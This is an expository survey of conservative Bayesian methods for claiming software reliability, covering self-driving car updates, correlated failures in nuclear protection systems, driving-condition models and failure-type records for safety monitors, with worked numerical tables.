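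The paper uses the plain statement of φ, although its evidence resembles the rain example. An assessor who could show that each type of scenario is equally dangerous in both seasons might be able to claim unconditional improvement instead.

A wrong belief about a new environment can be disastrous. Littlewood and colleagues recall that the Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4, in the belief that the new rocket's demands on it would be no greater. That belief was wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost.

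### Fleets that are updated often

Suppose a fleet drives about 17 million miles a month, as Waymo's does. If the previous version has driven 69 million miles without a death and φ is 0.99, the fleet needs about five weeks to drive the 19 million miles the new version requires. With a φ of 0.95 and no direct belief about the new version, it needs more than four months, and with a φ of 0.8 it needs almost eleven months. A company that updates its software every month would not finish even the shortest of these tests before releasing the next version.

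Small doubts also add up over a series of updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the chance that at least one of ten did so can be as high as 10%. The assessor can then be only 90% confident that the current version is no worse than the one ten updates ago. If that old version drove the 69 million miles, the current one needs another 117 million, well above the 69 million needed for a fresh start with 90% confidence in the current version. After about five such updates, the old record no longer reduces the miles needed. The records of the versions in between should help, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe using experience across several changes as an unsolved problem.

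A φ of 0.99 is a strong claim. The formula that gave a probability of 11 in 12 after ten successful projects gives 0.99 only after 98 earlier updates, none of which made the car worse. Nobody can directly observe whether an update changed a death rate of one in billions of miles, and crashes, near misses and simulated drives are only indirect evidence. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously use a φ of 0.5, because programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. In the car example, a φ of 0.5 would make the old record useless, because the new version would have to drive 303 million miles.

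The value of φ that an assessor can justify depends on the kind of update. A company that adds an independent monitor and changes nothing else may be able to argue for unconditional improvement. Retraining the main driving network, however, can correct some errors and introduce others, and no analysis shows that the new version's errors are a subset of the old version's. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that companies also change their cars to improve performance. Such a change gives no reason to expect better safety, so the assessor has no basis for a high φ and needs direct evidence about the new version.

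These results for cars assume that neither record contains a death. Salako and colleagues leave failures in A or B to future work. After a fatal accident, a company will probably issue an update and want to use a record that contains a death as evidence for a version that has hardly driven.

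## A nuclear protection system whose tests may not be independent

The worst-case priors described so far allow for unfavourable values of the failure probability X, but nearly all the calculations assume that tests are independent. If failures cluster, even a cautious prior for X can lead to an optimistic reliability claim.

### How successes cluster

Inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, and in many systems each input resembles the last. In an example from Salako and Zhao, an aircraft that flies into bad weather may stay for some time in conditions its software handles badly. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and cause more failures. In both cases, failures come in bursts separated by long runs of successes.

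For a given X, longer bursts must be rarer. Suppose a program fails on one demand in 1,000 on average. If its failures come singly, a test of 10,000 demands will almost certainly reveal at least one. If they come in bursts of about a hundred, a burst starts about once in 100,000 demands, and the same test will probably reveal no failures.

A faulty test can also produce a long run of successes. It may never generate the difficult demands, or its check of the outputs may miss failures.

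### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao represent this doubt with a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. Its two unknowns are X, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals X, the outcome of one test does not affect the next, so the tests are independent. If λ is larger than X, outcomes are positively correlated and tend to cluster, and if it is smaller, failures tend to be isolated.

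The two unknowns also determine h, the chance of a failure straight after a success. Over a long run, bursts of failures must start as often as they end, so (1 − X)h = X(1 − λ), which gives

h = (1 − λ)X ÷ (1 − X)

To pass n tests, the software has to succeed on the first and then avoid failing after each success, which happens with probability

(1 − X)(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹

The next table applies this formula to software that fails on one demand in 1,000.

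| λ | Average length of a burst | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | endless | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

When λ is 0.9, a series of tests provides about as much evidence as a series of independent tests a tenth as long. When λ is 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so later tests provide no further evidence about X.

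### The worst case for a protection system

Salako and Zhao's first example is a reactor protection system with a claim bound p of 0.0001, a figure from the Sizewell B assessment. The assessor states a complete prior for X, a probability that outcomes are positively correlated (δ here), and a probability that they are negatively correlated. The remaining probability is the assessor's confidence that outcomes are independent.

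The assessor has fixed the distribution of X, so the worst case depends only on which values of X go with correlated tests. In the worst-case prior, all of δ falls on software that misses the bound, and λ is 1 there, so this software is almost certain to pass. Negative correlation has no noticeable effect on the result when the record contains no failures.

The paper compares three assessors who all expect one failure in 10,000 demands but have differently shaped priors. Their initial confidence in the bound is 60%, 63% and 83%. For the second assessor, the paper's formula gives these results.

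| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Worst case, δ = 1% | Worst case, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 94% | 77% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 90% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 50% | 17% |

An assessor who assumes independence reaches 95% confidence after about 20,000 tests. With 1% doubt about independence, guaranteed confidence peaks at 94.6%. It declines after its peak in both columns with doubt, and Salako and Zhao prove that it tends to zero for any positive δ.

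Confidence falls because good software is also unlikely to produce a very long clean record. A program with an X of 0.00005 meets the bound comfortably, but if its tests are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 of them. Bad software with λ at 1 passes with probability 0.9999, however long the test. As the clean record grows, bad software with λ at 1 therefore becomes a better explanation for it than all but the very best software.

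The third assessor's prior puts much more weight on values of X very close to zero. With the same 5% doubt, this assessor still has 93% confidence after 100,000 tests and 91% after a million. How much confidence is lost by doubting independence therefore depends heavily on the part of the prior that describes nearly perfect software, and tests can do little to check that part.

### What a small doubt costs

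In their second paper, Salako and Zhao replace the complete prior with the partial prior from earlier sections, a confidence θ that X is at most ε. If δ is smaller than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence after n successes is, to a very close approximation,

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p)ⁿ + δ(1 − p)]

This is the earlier formula with one more term, δ(1 − p), which does not shrink as n grows. The table applies it to the example from the first section, with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001.

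| Doubt δ | Tests needed for 95% | Highest guaranteed confidence | Confidence after 20,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 830 | approaches 100% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 1,010 | 98.1%, after 4,400 tests | 92% |
| 2% | 1,310 | 96.6%, after 3,600 tests | 86% |
| 3% | 2,130 | 95.2%, after 3,000 tests | 80% |
| 5% | never enough | 92.9%, after 2,200 tests | 71% |

A doubt of 1% lengthens the test by about a fifth, and a doubt of 3% makes it two and a half times as long. If the doubt is slightly above 3%, the claim becomes unattainable. An assessor with a modest claim and a small doubt can therefore use the method, provided the test is short enough that good software will probably pass.

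Belief that the software may be fault-free prevents the decline, because fault-free software passes a test of any length. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free and wants to claim that X is at most 0.0001. Guaranteed confidence then rises steadily, but only to

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − p)δ]

which is 93.3% for a 5% doubt. To reach 95%, the assessor must be about 19 times as confident that the software is fault-free as that its tests are correlated, so δ can be at most 3.7%. If δ is 30% or more, testing achieves practically nothing and confidence stays at 70%.

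The difference between "fault-free" and "very good" can be very large. Suppose a system has passed 100,000 tests, and the assessor wants the lowest bound on X that holds with 99% confidence.

| Doubt δ | Bound if 70% confident that X = 0 | Bound if 70% confident that X ≤ 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.000037 | 0.000047 |
| 0.25% | 0.000042 | 0.000080 |
| 0.35% | 0.000044 | 0.26 |

The paper gives 0.1 for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.26. Either number is useless as a safety claim. No assessor can tell a doubt of 0.25% from one of 0.35%, so the calculation cannot give a dependable bound for the second set of beliefs. But it shows that the apparent bound of 0.000047 depends almost entirely on the independence assumption.

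### When a failure raises confidence

If the tests are independent, a failure always reduces confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao found that when independence is in doubt, a record with a few failures can support more confidence than one with none.

This is because success can never follow failure if λ is 1, so a single failure between two successes rules out that value, the most damaging explanation of the record. The next table uses the same 90% confidence that X is at most 0.0001, a doubt of 1% and the claim that X is at most 0.001. It also assumes that X is at least 0.00001, because without a lower bound a single failure would reduce the guarantee to zero.

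| Tests | Guaranteed confidence, no failures | Guaranteed confidence, one isolated failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 19% |
| 4,400 | 98% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 88% |
| 200,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

In a short test, a record with one failure is worse than a record with none, as usual. The two are about equally good at 7,000 tests, and beyond that the record with a failure is better. Bad software can still produce a single failure in 20,000 tests, but only by coincidence. Even at the λ most favourable to such software, about 0.9, bursts average ten failures, so the test must contain exactly one burst, and that burst must stop after a single failure.

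The last two rows show that the beliefs Salako and Zhao state do not guarantee their conclusion that confidence after a failure eventually approaches certainty. For a longer test, the assessor's beliefs permit a λ closer to 1, where bursts are rarer. The chance that bad software produces the record then falls only as the inverse square of the number of tests. For good software with an X of 0.0001, the chance falls exponentially, so bad software eventually becomes the more likely explanation of the record.

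In an example about fatal accidents in self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao find that each additional accident greatly increases the mileage needed, and consecutive accidents increase it further. Some combinations of belief and evidence also make testing futile. If failures are isolated and δ is at least θ, the assessor's beliefs allow λ to be 1 for all the good software. The isolated failures rule that software out, so guaranteed confidence is zero from then on.

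This doesn't make failures desirable. Part of the reassurance comes from learning that the test can detect a failure, and engineers can check that directly by testing a version with a known fault.

### A driving classifier

Demands on a reactor's protection system are rare, but a self-driving car's software makes decisions continually. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad tested the independence assumption for the safety monitor mentioned earlier, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In consecutive entries of their sample log, the car approaches an object at almost constant speed, and the distance falls from 24.6 metres to 23.9 and then 23.1. The monitor is classifying nearly the same scene each time, so the independence of these classifications is doubtful. If a monitor ran ten times a second, 50,000 classifications would take less than an hour and a half and might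 cover only a few hundred distinct situations.

Their model extends Klotz's by distinguishing two kinds of error, needless interventions and missed dangers. The chance of each outcome depends on the previous outcome. The assessor has confidence θ that the classifier errs at most once in 10,000 classifications, both overall and after each kind of outcome. The assessor also has confidence η that the outcomes are i.i.d. The assessor wants to claim an error probability of at most 0.01.

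Salako and Muhammad computed the worst case numerically for error-free records. Confidence rose at first for every value of η they tried. With any doubt about independence, confidence later fell, tending to zero, because a classifier that fails to meet the bound can still have a long error-free run while driving conditions stay easy. The closer η and θ were to 1, the longer the result stayed near the one for independent outcomes. The reversal is therefore not limited to Klotz's two-outcome model. However, the bound here is a hundred times looser than the target and far looser than any bound on fatal accidents.

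### The objection to software failure statistics

Some engineers think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Daniels and Tudor (2022) call it "fundamentally flawed" to model software failures as independent trials with a constant probability. In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to a counter every time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong output. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

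They concede that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no information from one run to the next. Otherwise, they say, it makes people too confident in testing and service history. They note that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not endorse software failure rates, whereas IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence. They propose instead to write better requirements and use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In support of the aviation approach, they report that in nearly 30 years investigators have attributed no loss of a passenger airliner to software developed under the standard failing to implement its requirements.

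Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that some of these examples show misuse of statistics, such as the textbook mistake of testing a date-dependent program without sampling the dates on which it will run. They find independence plausible for reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands, and say that more general models exist for other systems. They also point out that the appeal to 30 years of safe flying is itself an informal statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to estimate how likely the standard is to produce a sufficiently safe system next time. Such an estimate could be evidence for a prior.

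Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the example with the counter never defines a trial. For a device that shuts down a reactor, a trial can begin with all memory reset and end with the device's response, so earlier trials cannot affect it. This is a good answer if the device also resets between demands in service. If it runs continuously in service, a test with resets would never reach the 65,536th run and would miss the fault.

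Ladkin accepts that an unrecognised input can mislead any statistical evaluation. In one incident, a ship's radar stopped working when experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea. The manufacturer said the radar did not use these signals, but a small component inside it relied on them for timing.

### How far doubt can go into the inference

Salako and Zhao offer a more general reply to such criticism. An assessor who doubts a model can replace it with a slightly larger one that includes the original as a special case, state how strongly they doubt the original, and recompute the worst case. The doubt matters only if the result changes substantially, in which case the assessor knows which assumption needs evidence.

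This works only for departures that the larger model includes. In the Klotz model, the chance of failure is the same after one success as after 65,535, so no value of δ can represent the counter. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model excludes dependence that varies over time, such as that caused by seasonal weather or software updates.

The counter mainly makes the assessor wrong about the next run, rather than about a bound on X. If the program gives one wrong output every 65,536 runs, its long-run failure probability is about 0.000015, so a claim that X is at most 0.001 is true. Where failure probabilities change over time, Salako and Zhao recommend predicting failure-free operation instead of bounding X.

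That kind of claim avoids the problem with clustering but not the one with counters. In the section on a small fleet, 90% confidence that a system is fault-free guaranteed a 97.4% chance that it would run as far again without failing as it already had. Under the Klotz model, that figure stays practically the same for any δ. Only h, the chance of failure after a success, affects an uninterrupted run, and the earlier worst case already allowed a faulty system's failure probability to take any value. But a hidden counter can let a faulty system pass every test and fail on the next demand. If the model includes all such systems, the guarantee drops to the original 90% and stays there however many tests the system passes.

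The assessor therefore has to rule out some kinds of dependence by engineering. For a protection system, testers can make the test outcomes independent by drawing each demand at random from the operational profile and resetting the software between demands. They still need evidence that the profile is right, that the checks catch failures and that the system restarts in the same way in service. Inspection and formal methods can help show that the restarts match, and can find a counter that no practical test would reach. For a car on a public road, testers cannot reset the traffic or randomise the weather, so the calculation still has to include doubt about independence.

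## Records that leave out driving conditions or types of failure

In most of the calculations so far, a test record consists of two numbers, n tests and k failures. A mile on an empty motorway counts as much as a mile through a city in heavy rain, and a monitor that brakes for no reason counts the same as one that misses a pedestrian. Researchers disagree about whether conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is still conservative with such records.

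### Five driving conditions and 500 miles

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) calls any calculation "black box" if it uses only the total miles and the total accidents. Popov's alternative divides driving into conditions, for example by road type and weather. Each condition has its own accident probability per mile and share of the driving. The overall accident probability per mile, X, is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the shares.

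The assessor knows neither the probabilities nor the shares, so both need priors. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) developed the method in *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* for web services whose use in operation may differ from what testers expected or change over time.

Popov's example has five driving conditions. The prior for the accident probability in each condition is a Beta distribution. The prior for the share of miles driven in each condition is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for proportions that add up to 1. Its parameters are 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, as if the assessor had already watched 100 typical miles and counted how many fell in each condition.

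Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. The method uses these miles to update the accident probability in each condition and also adds them to the counts behind the shares.

| Condition | Share before | Expected accident probability before | Test miles | Share after | Expected accident probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0066 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0025 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0022 |
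| 3 | 40% | 0.0013 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0020 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.0025 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0021 |
| All driving | 100% | 0.0023 | 500 | 100% | 0.0025 |

After 500 miles without an accident, the expected accident probability falls in every condition but rises overall. Condition 1 is the most dangerous, and the assessor expected it to make up 10% of the driving. The cars drove a quarter of their miles in it, which raises its expected share to almost 23%. This increase outweighs the drop in accident probability within each condition. If the shares had stayed at their prior values, the same miles would have lowered the expected X from 0.0023 to 0.0020.

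A black-box calculation cannot produce this result because it has no shares to update. Starting from the same distribution for X, it counts 500 accident-free miles as evidence of reliability wherever the cars drove them.

### The comparison with CBI

Popov then compares how much confidence three methods give that X is at most 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. Zhao and colleagues developed one of them, the CBI method, for road testing. In it, the assessor states a confidence θ that X is at most ε. Popov reports confidences of 0.028, 0.536 and 0.926 for CBI, and 0.023, 0.361 and 0.763 for the detailed model. Because CBI gives more confidence in all three bounds, Popov concludes that it does not guarantee a conservative answer.

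The last two CBI figures are wrong. Popov took θ from the complete prior, which gives a 41.2% probability that X is at most 0.002 and an 82.1% probability that it is at most 0.003. The calculation then places all of the 41.2% or 82.1% at 0.001, although the complete prior puts only 2.8% at or below that value. This treats the good cars as far better than the assessor believes they are, so 500 accident-free miles strongly favour them.

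The published table contains a sign of the error. For the bound of 0.003, it reports 0.926 for CBI, but a black-box calculation with the complete prior gives 0.912. The complete prior is one of the priors that fit the stated belief, so the worst case over all of them, which CBI is meant to give, cannot be higher than 0.912.

The correct worst case for the bound of 0.002 assumes that the assessor states only the 41.2% confidence in that bound. The least favourable prior then puts 41.2% of its probability exactly at 0.002 and the rest just above it. No amount of driving data can distinguish two values so close together, so the confidence stays at 0.412. For the same reason, it stays at 0.821 for the bound of 0.003. The next table compares these figures with those from the other methods. The last row shows the result of using the detailed model with the shares left at their prior values.

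| Method, after 500 accident-free miles | X ≤ 0.001 | X ≤ 0.002 | X ≤ 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box with the complete prior | 0.054 | 0.560 | 0.912 |
| CBI as published | 0.028 | 0.536 | 0.926 |
| CBI, stating only the confidence in the claimed bound | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.821 |
| CBI, stating all three confidences | 0.039 | 0.454 | 0.862 |
| Detailed model, shares updated by the test miles | 0.023 | 0.361 | 0.763 |
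| Detailed model, shares left alone | about 0.06 | about 0.58 | about 0.92 |

Popov's conclusion still holds after the correction, because the corrected CBI figures are still above those of the detailed model, though the gap is smaller. In this example, the gap comes entirely from treating the test miles as evidence about where the cars will drive in future. In the last row, where the test miles do not change the shares, the detailed model gives roughly the same confidence as the black box and more than CBI. Dividing the driving into conditions therefore does not by itself make the assessment more pessimistic here.

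If an assessor states only the 2.8% confidence in the 0.001 bound, CBI gives 0.046 and 0.073 for the higher bounds, far below the detailed model's figures. Whether CBI looks optimistic or extremely pessimistic here therefore depends on which of the prior's probabilities the assessor states.

### Whether test miles predict future driving

If the cars carried passengers who chose the destinations, the 500 miles are a sample of real use, and the assessor is right to update the share of miles in each condition. The assessor expected one mile in ten to be in condition 1, but one in four was, so the cars face more danger than the assessor thought. The prior confidence of 41.2% was for a car driving in the expected mix of conditions. CBI takes that figure as given and cannot correct it from a record that leaves out conditions.

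If engineers chose the routes, the miles are weak evidence of how customers will use the cars. Test teams often seek out difficult conditions because they learn more there. The following table applies Popov's priors to three ways of driving 500 accident-free miles.

| Where the cars drove the 500 miles | Expected X, shares updated | Expected X, shares left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Popov's example | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
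| All in condition 3, the safest | 0.0012 | 0.0022 |
| All in condition 1, the most dangerous | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |

Before the test, the expected X was 0.0023. If customers drive in the mix that the assessor expected, test miles in condition 1 are the most useful, because the car is most likely to crash there. Updating the shares reverses the order, halving the expected X for a company that tested only on the safest roads and slightly raising it for one that tested only on the most dangerous. A company that knew the rule could improve its result by avoiding difficult roads.

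Popov warns about this kind of testing, noting that many miles in easy conditions do not show that a car is ready for difficult ones. But the equations do not prevent the problem if the shares are estimated from the test miles.

When records leave out driving conditions, the share of driving done in each condition can be taken from another source. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), each car estimates its own mix of conditions from its own driving and takes the accident probabilities from the whole fleet. A car that drives mostly in heavy traffic can then get a warning that does not apply to the others. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes pooling counts from all the systems in service to keep the mix up to date. Before a car enters service, outside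 evidence can help, such as the weather statistics, traffic measurements and records of route use listed by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues.

Keeping the accident probabilities separate from each condition's share of the driving also makes a record easier to reuse. After Popov's 500 miles, the expected X is 0.0020 in a city where condition 1 makes up 10% of the driving and condition 3 makes up 40%. In a second city, where those two shares are swapped, it is 0.0030. The other shares are 20%, 25% and 5% in both cities. A company moving to the second city would know it needs more evidence about condition 1, but would not have to repeat the whole test.

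### Allowing for a mix that nobody knows

Someone still has to supply the shares. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, object that an assessor with only a short usage log can seldom justify a single Dirichlet prior, because it amounts to a definite belief about how people will use the system. They use an interval for each share instead. If s is the weight given to the prior, measured in demands, and a usage log contains M demands of which j are of a certain kind, the expected share of that kind lies between

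j ÷ (s + M) and (j + s) ÷ (s + M)

With s = 2, a log with 2 difficult trips out of 20 gives a range of 9% to 18% for the share of difficult trips, and a log with 20 out of 200 gives 9.9% to 10.9%. An assessor who wants a conservative answer uses the least favourable mix in the range.

Their case study assesses language models that read chemical hazard statements from web pages. They had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of demands were for substances with a single hazard statement. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% increased the width of the range for the system's failure probability from 0.026 to 0.038. In this example, uncertainty about usage added less to the range than uncertainty about the models did.

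Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, need no prior at all. They consider a protection system that handles several classes of demand and has passed all its tests. If it has passed nᵢ tests of class i, and that class will make up a share sᵢ of the demands in service, the 95% classical bound on X is approximately

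3.0 × (the largest value of sᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

A test record with no failures limits the expected number of failures across the whole test to about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. In the worst case, all of these expected failures come from the class with the highest ratio of use in service to tests. When the tests cover the classes in the same proportions as in service, every class has the same ratio and the bound is the usual 3.0 ÷ n.

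In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a bound of 0.001. Only six of the tests are of the rarest class, because engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If that class's share turns out to be 10.2%, the formula raises the bound to 0.051. The exact calculation gives 0.040, which is 40 times the original bound.

Engineers can protect against such a surprise with relatively few extra tests if they plan for it. With 300 extra tests of the rare class, a tenth of the original number of tests, the bound rises only to 0.0022. With 300 extra tests of each of the five classes, it stays at 0.001 as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points. If the engineers know nothing about the mix, they must test every class as though it were the only one, which takes five times the original number of tests.

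For Popov's 500 miles and the mix of conditions the assessor originally expected, the formula gives a bound of about 0.012, twice what 500 miles in the right proportions would support. The bound is this high because condition 4 makes up 30% of the expected driving but only 76 of the test miles. Condition 1 is more dangerous according to the assessor's prior, but the cars drove more test miles in it than its share required. The classical bound ignores the prior and depends only on how well the test miles cover the expected driving.

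All of these methods need a record of the conditions. Popov looked for real data to test the detailed model and found that the accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany do not seem to contain enough detail. The example is invented, and its car would be expected to have an accident about every 435 miles, so it does not show how large the effect would be for deaths.

The detailed model also makes the strong assumption that the accident probabilities in the five conditions are independent, so the assessor learns nothing about driving in the dark from a safe mile in the rain. The black-box model, by contrast, in effect treats each mile as equally good evidence about every condition. Popov acknowledges that the truth probably lies in between, since one software fault may cause accidents in several conditions. To model that, the assessor would have to state how strongly the conditions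 are related, and Popov leaves how to obtain such numbers to later work.

### After two accidents

Popov's second complaint in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is that CBI overreacts to accidents. In another version of the example, one of the cars has two accidents in the same 500 miles, and CBI's confidence that X is at most 0.002 drops to 0.00003. Popov calls the difference between the methods small when there are no accidents, but considers CBI too conservative to be useful after two accidents.

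Two accidents in 500 miles is a rate of 0.004 per mile, twice the claimed bound, so confidence should fall. Popov's table gives 0.560 for the black box with the complete prior and 0.336 for the detailed model. Both numbers appear to be mistakes, and the first repeats the result for no accidents. The distributions listed in the paper imply about 0.28 for the black box and about 0.11 for the detailed model, which are still thousands of times higher than the CBI figure.

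The confidence is this low because Popov set the floor on X at 0.00001. As in the earlier example of a car with one death, when there have been accidents, the worst-case prior has its good part at the floor, where accidents are least likely. The probability that a car at the floor has two accidents is proportional to the square of the floor, so raising the floor tenfold, to 0.0001, would raise the confidence about a hundredfold, to 0.003.

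Under the complete prior, the probability that X is below 0.0005 is less than 0.1%. Suppose the assessor includes this information by assigning 0.1% to values up to 0.0005 and 41.1% to values between 0.0005 and 0.002. The worst-case confidence after two accidents then rises from 0.003% to about 6%, roughly half the confidence under the detailed model.

Popov is therefore right that the two-number version of CBI is of little use after an accident. But the extreme result in this example reflects how much the assessor left unspecified about good cars before the test, and does not show that worst-case reasoning has to be this extreme.

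### False alarms and missed hazards

Salako and Muhammad study a different gap in the record. The safety monitor from the previous section can fail by raising a false alarm, which leads to a needless intervention, or by missing a hazard. If u is the probability of a false alarm on one classification and v is the probability of a missed hazard, then X = u + v. The claim is still that X is at most p, which counts both kinds of failure equally.

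The assessor is 90% confident that X is at most ε, here 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants 95% confidence in the bound p. If the monitor has not failed, the probability of the record depends only on u + v, so how X divides between the two types does not matter. The earlier formula for a car then gives the required number of tests.

After a failure, the result depends on whether the assessor knows its type and on what the assessor believes about very good monitors. Salako and Muhammad consider two versions of the floor:

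- X as a whole is at least some tiny value;
- u and v are each at least some tiny value, such as 10⁻¹⁵.

The first version allows monitors whose failures are all missed hazards, and monitors whose failures are all false alarms. Suppose the one observed failure is a false alarm. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on monitors that cannot raise false alarms, so this observation rules them all out. Guaranteed confidence drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.

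The second version rules out such monitors, so confidence can recover. The next table, calculated from their theorems, shows how many more successes are needed to return to 95% confidence after one failure, when both types have a floor of 10⁻¹⁵.

| Successes before the failure | Further successes if the assessor ignores the type | Further successes if the assessor uses the type |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
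| 1 billion | 15 billion | 18 billion |
| 20 billion | 62 billion | 320 billion |
| 98 billion | 8.9 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 900 billion | 9.1 billion | 14 trillion |

The type hardly matters for shorter records, where the worst case in both columns is a good monitor for which the observed failure was almost impossible. For the longest records, the columns differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

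By that stage the claimed bound p is very close to ε, so if the assessor ignores the type of failure, one failure changes the odds very little, as in the earlier example of a car with one death. If the assessor knows that the failure was a false alarm, the least favourable good monitor has X equal to ε, of which only 10⁻¹⁵ is false alarms and the rest is missed hazards. A false alarm is about 110,000 times as likely from the monitor just above the bound as from this one. Cancelling that factor takes about 15 times as many successes as the monitor had before the failure.

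These numbers would be absurd for deaths per mile, but a monitor makes many classifications. Suppose one runs ten times a second in a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's does, at the 25 miles per hour that RAND assumed. The fleet would produce 9 billion classifications in under two weeks and 14 trillion in nearly fifty years. (Neighbouring classifications are not independent, as the previous section explained, so neither figure is a realistic test plan.)

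Using the type of failure has only a small disadvantage when the claim is modest. One example is the classifier from earlier sections, with 90% confidence that X is at most 0.0001 and a claimed bound of 0.001, if we assume that each type of failure has a probability of at least 0.000001.

| Failures in the record | Total tests, ignoring types | Total tests, using types, least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
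| 0 | 830 | 830 |
| 1 | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 13,200 | 16,200 |

With two failures, the least favourable case is that both are of the same type. One failure of each type requires 13,200 tests, the same number as when the types are ignored.

### The reply to Popov

Salako and Muhammad use this result to answer Popov. CBI's guarantee holds only for the same stated beliefs, evidence and statistical model. Adding evidence, such as the types of failure or the driving conditions, changes the problem and can lower the answer. Salako and Muhammad think Popov's CBI results would have been conservative if Popov had taken the driving conditions into account.

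This is correct, and it matches the results in earlier sections where an assessor changed the claim or the model. Accepting it also means accepting much of what Popov wanted to show. Looking more closely at driving conditions or failure types can make a CBI result for a fleet's total mileage worse, but a regulator who sees that result may take "conservative" to mean that a closer look could only improve it.

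The reply leaves out the share of driving done in each condition. Dividing the miles by condition would not be enough to reproduce Popov's pessimism, because all of the pessimism in the example comes from the new mix of conditions. A version of CBI for several conditions would also need stated beliefs about future use, and Salako and Muhammad do not develop such a version.

### Taking the least favourable split

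Often the assessor knows that k failures occurred but has no record of their types. Salako and Muhammad handle this by calculating the guaranteed confidence for every possible split of the k failures by type and using the lowest. For two failures, the splits are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each.

For any single prior, the confidence without knowledge of the types is an average of the confidences for the possible splits, weighted by the probability of each split given the total. An average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so the lowest confidence over all the splits and permitted priors is never higher than the result that ignores the types.

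By the same argument, the simpler result may not be optimistic. An assessor who does not know the types has used all the available evidence, and no permitted prior gives them lower confidence. The result is optimistic only compared with what someone with the missing labels might conclude.

The comparison can also look paradoxical. Suppose only X as a whole has a floor, of 0.000001, and the classifier from the table above has failed once in 7,700 tests. If the record omits the type of failure, the guaranteed confidence is 95%. Once the assessor learns the type, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard. The assessor therefore knows in advance that either answer will have this effect. This can happen because the worst-case prior is different for each answer, while any single prior has to average over both. It is called dilation in the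 theory of imprecise probability.

Using the lowest split still has a practical benefit, because it gives companies a reason to collect labels and hand them over. If a regulator accepted unlabelled failures at face value, a company could get a better result by deleting the labels. Under Salako and Muhammad's rule, a record with labels always supports at least as much confidence as the same record without them.

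### What the rule costs and leaves out

How much the missing detail weakens the claim depends on the floor. If the assessor can justify a floor only for X as a whole, every split containing a failure gives zero, so the rule returns zero after the first failure and further testing doesn't help. To get a result above zero, the assessor needs evidence that even the best monitors sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss hazards. The evidence on false alarms could combine the rates that similar monitors have achieved with data on how often the car is in no danger, since a false alarm can occur only then. The evidence on missed hazards would have to include how often real hazards occur.

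The alternative is to keep better records, but a monitor's failures are hard to label when it acts on its own decisions. If it allows a manoeuvre and a collision follows, engineers can tell from the log that it missed a hazard. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been needless. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation, and real drivers might have reacted differently from the simulated ones. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how far the assessor trusts the simulator. Salako and Muhammad leave errors in this labelling out of their model.

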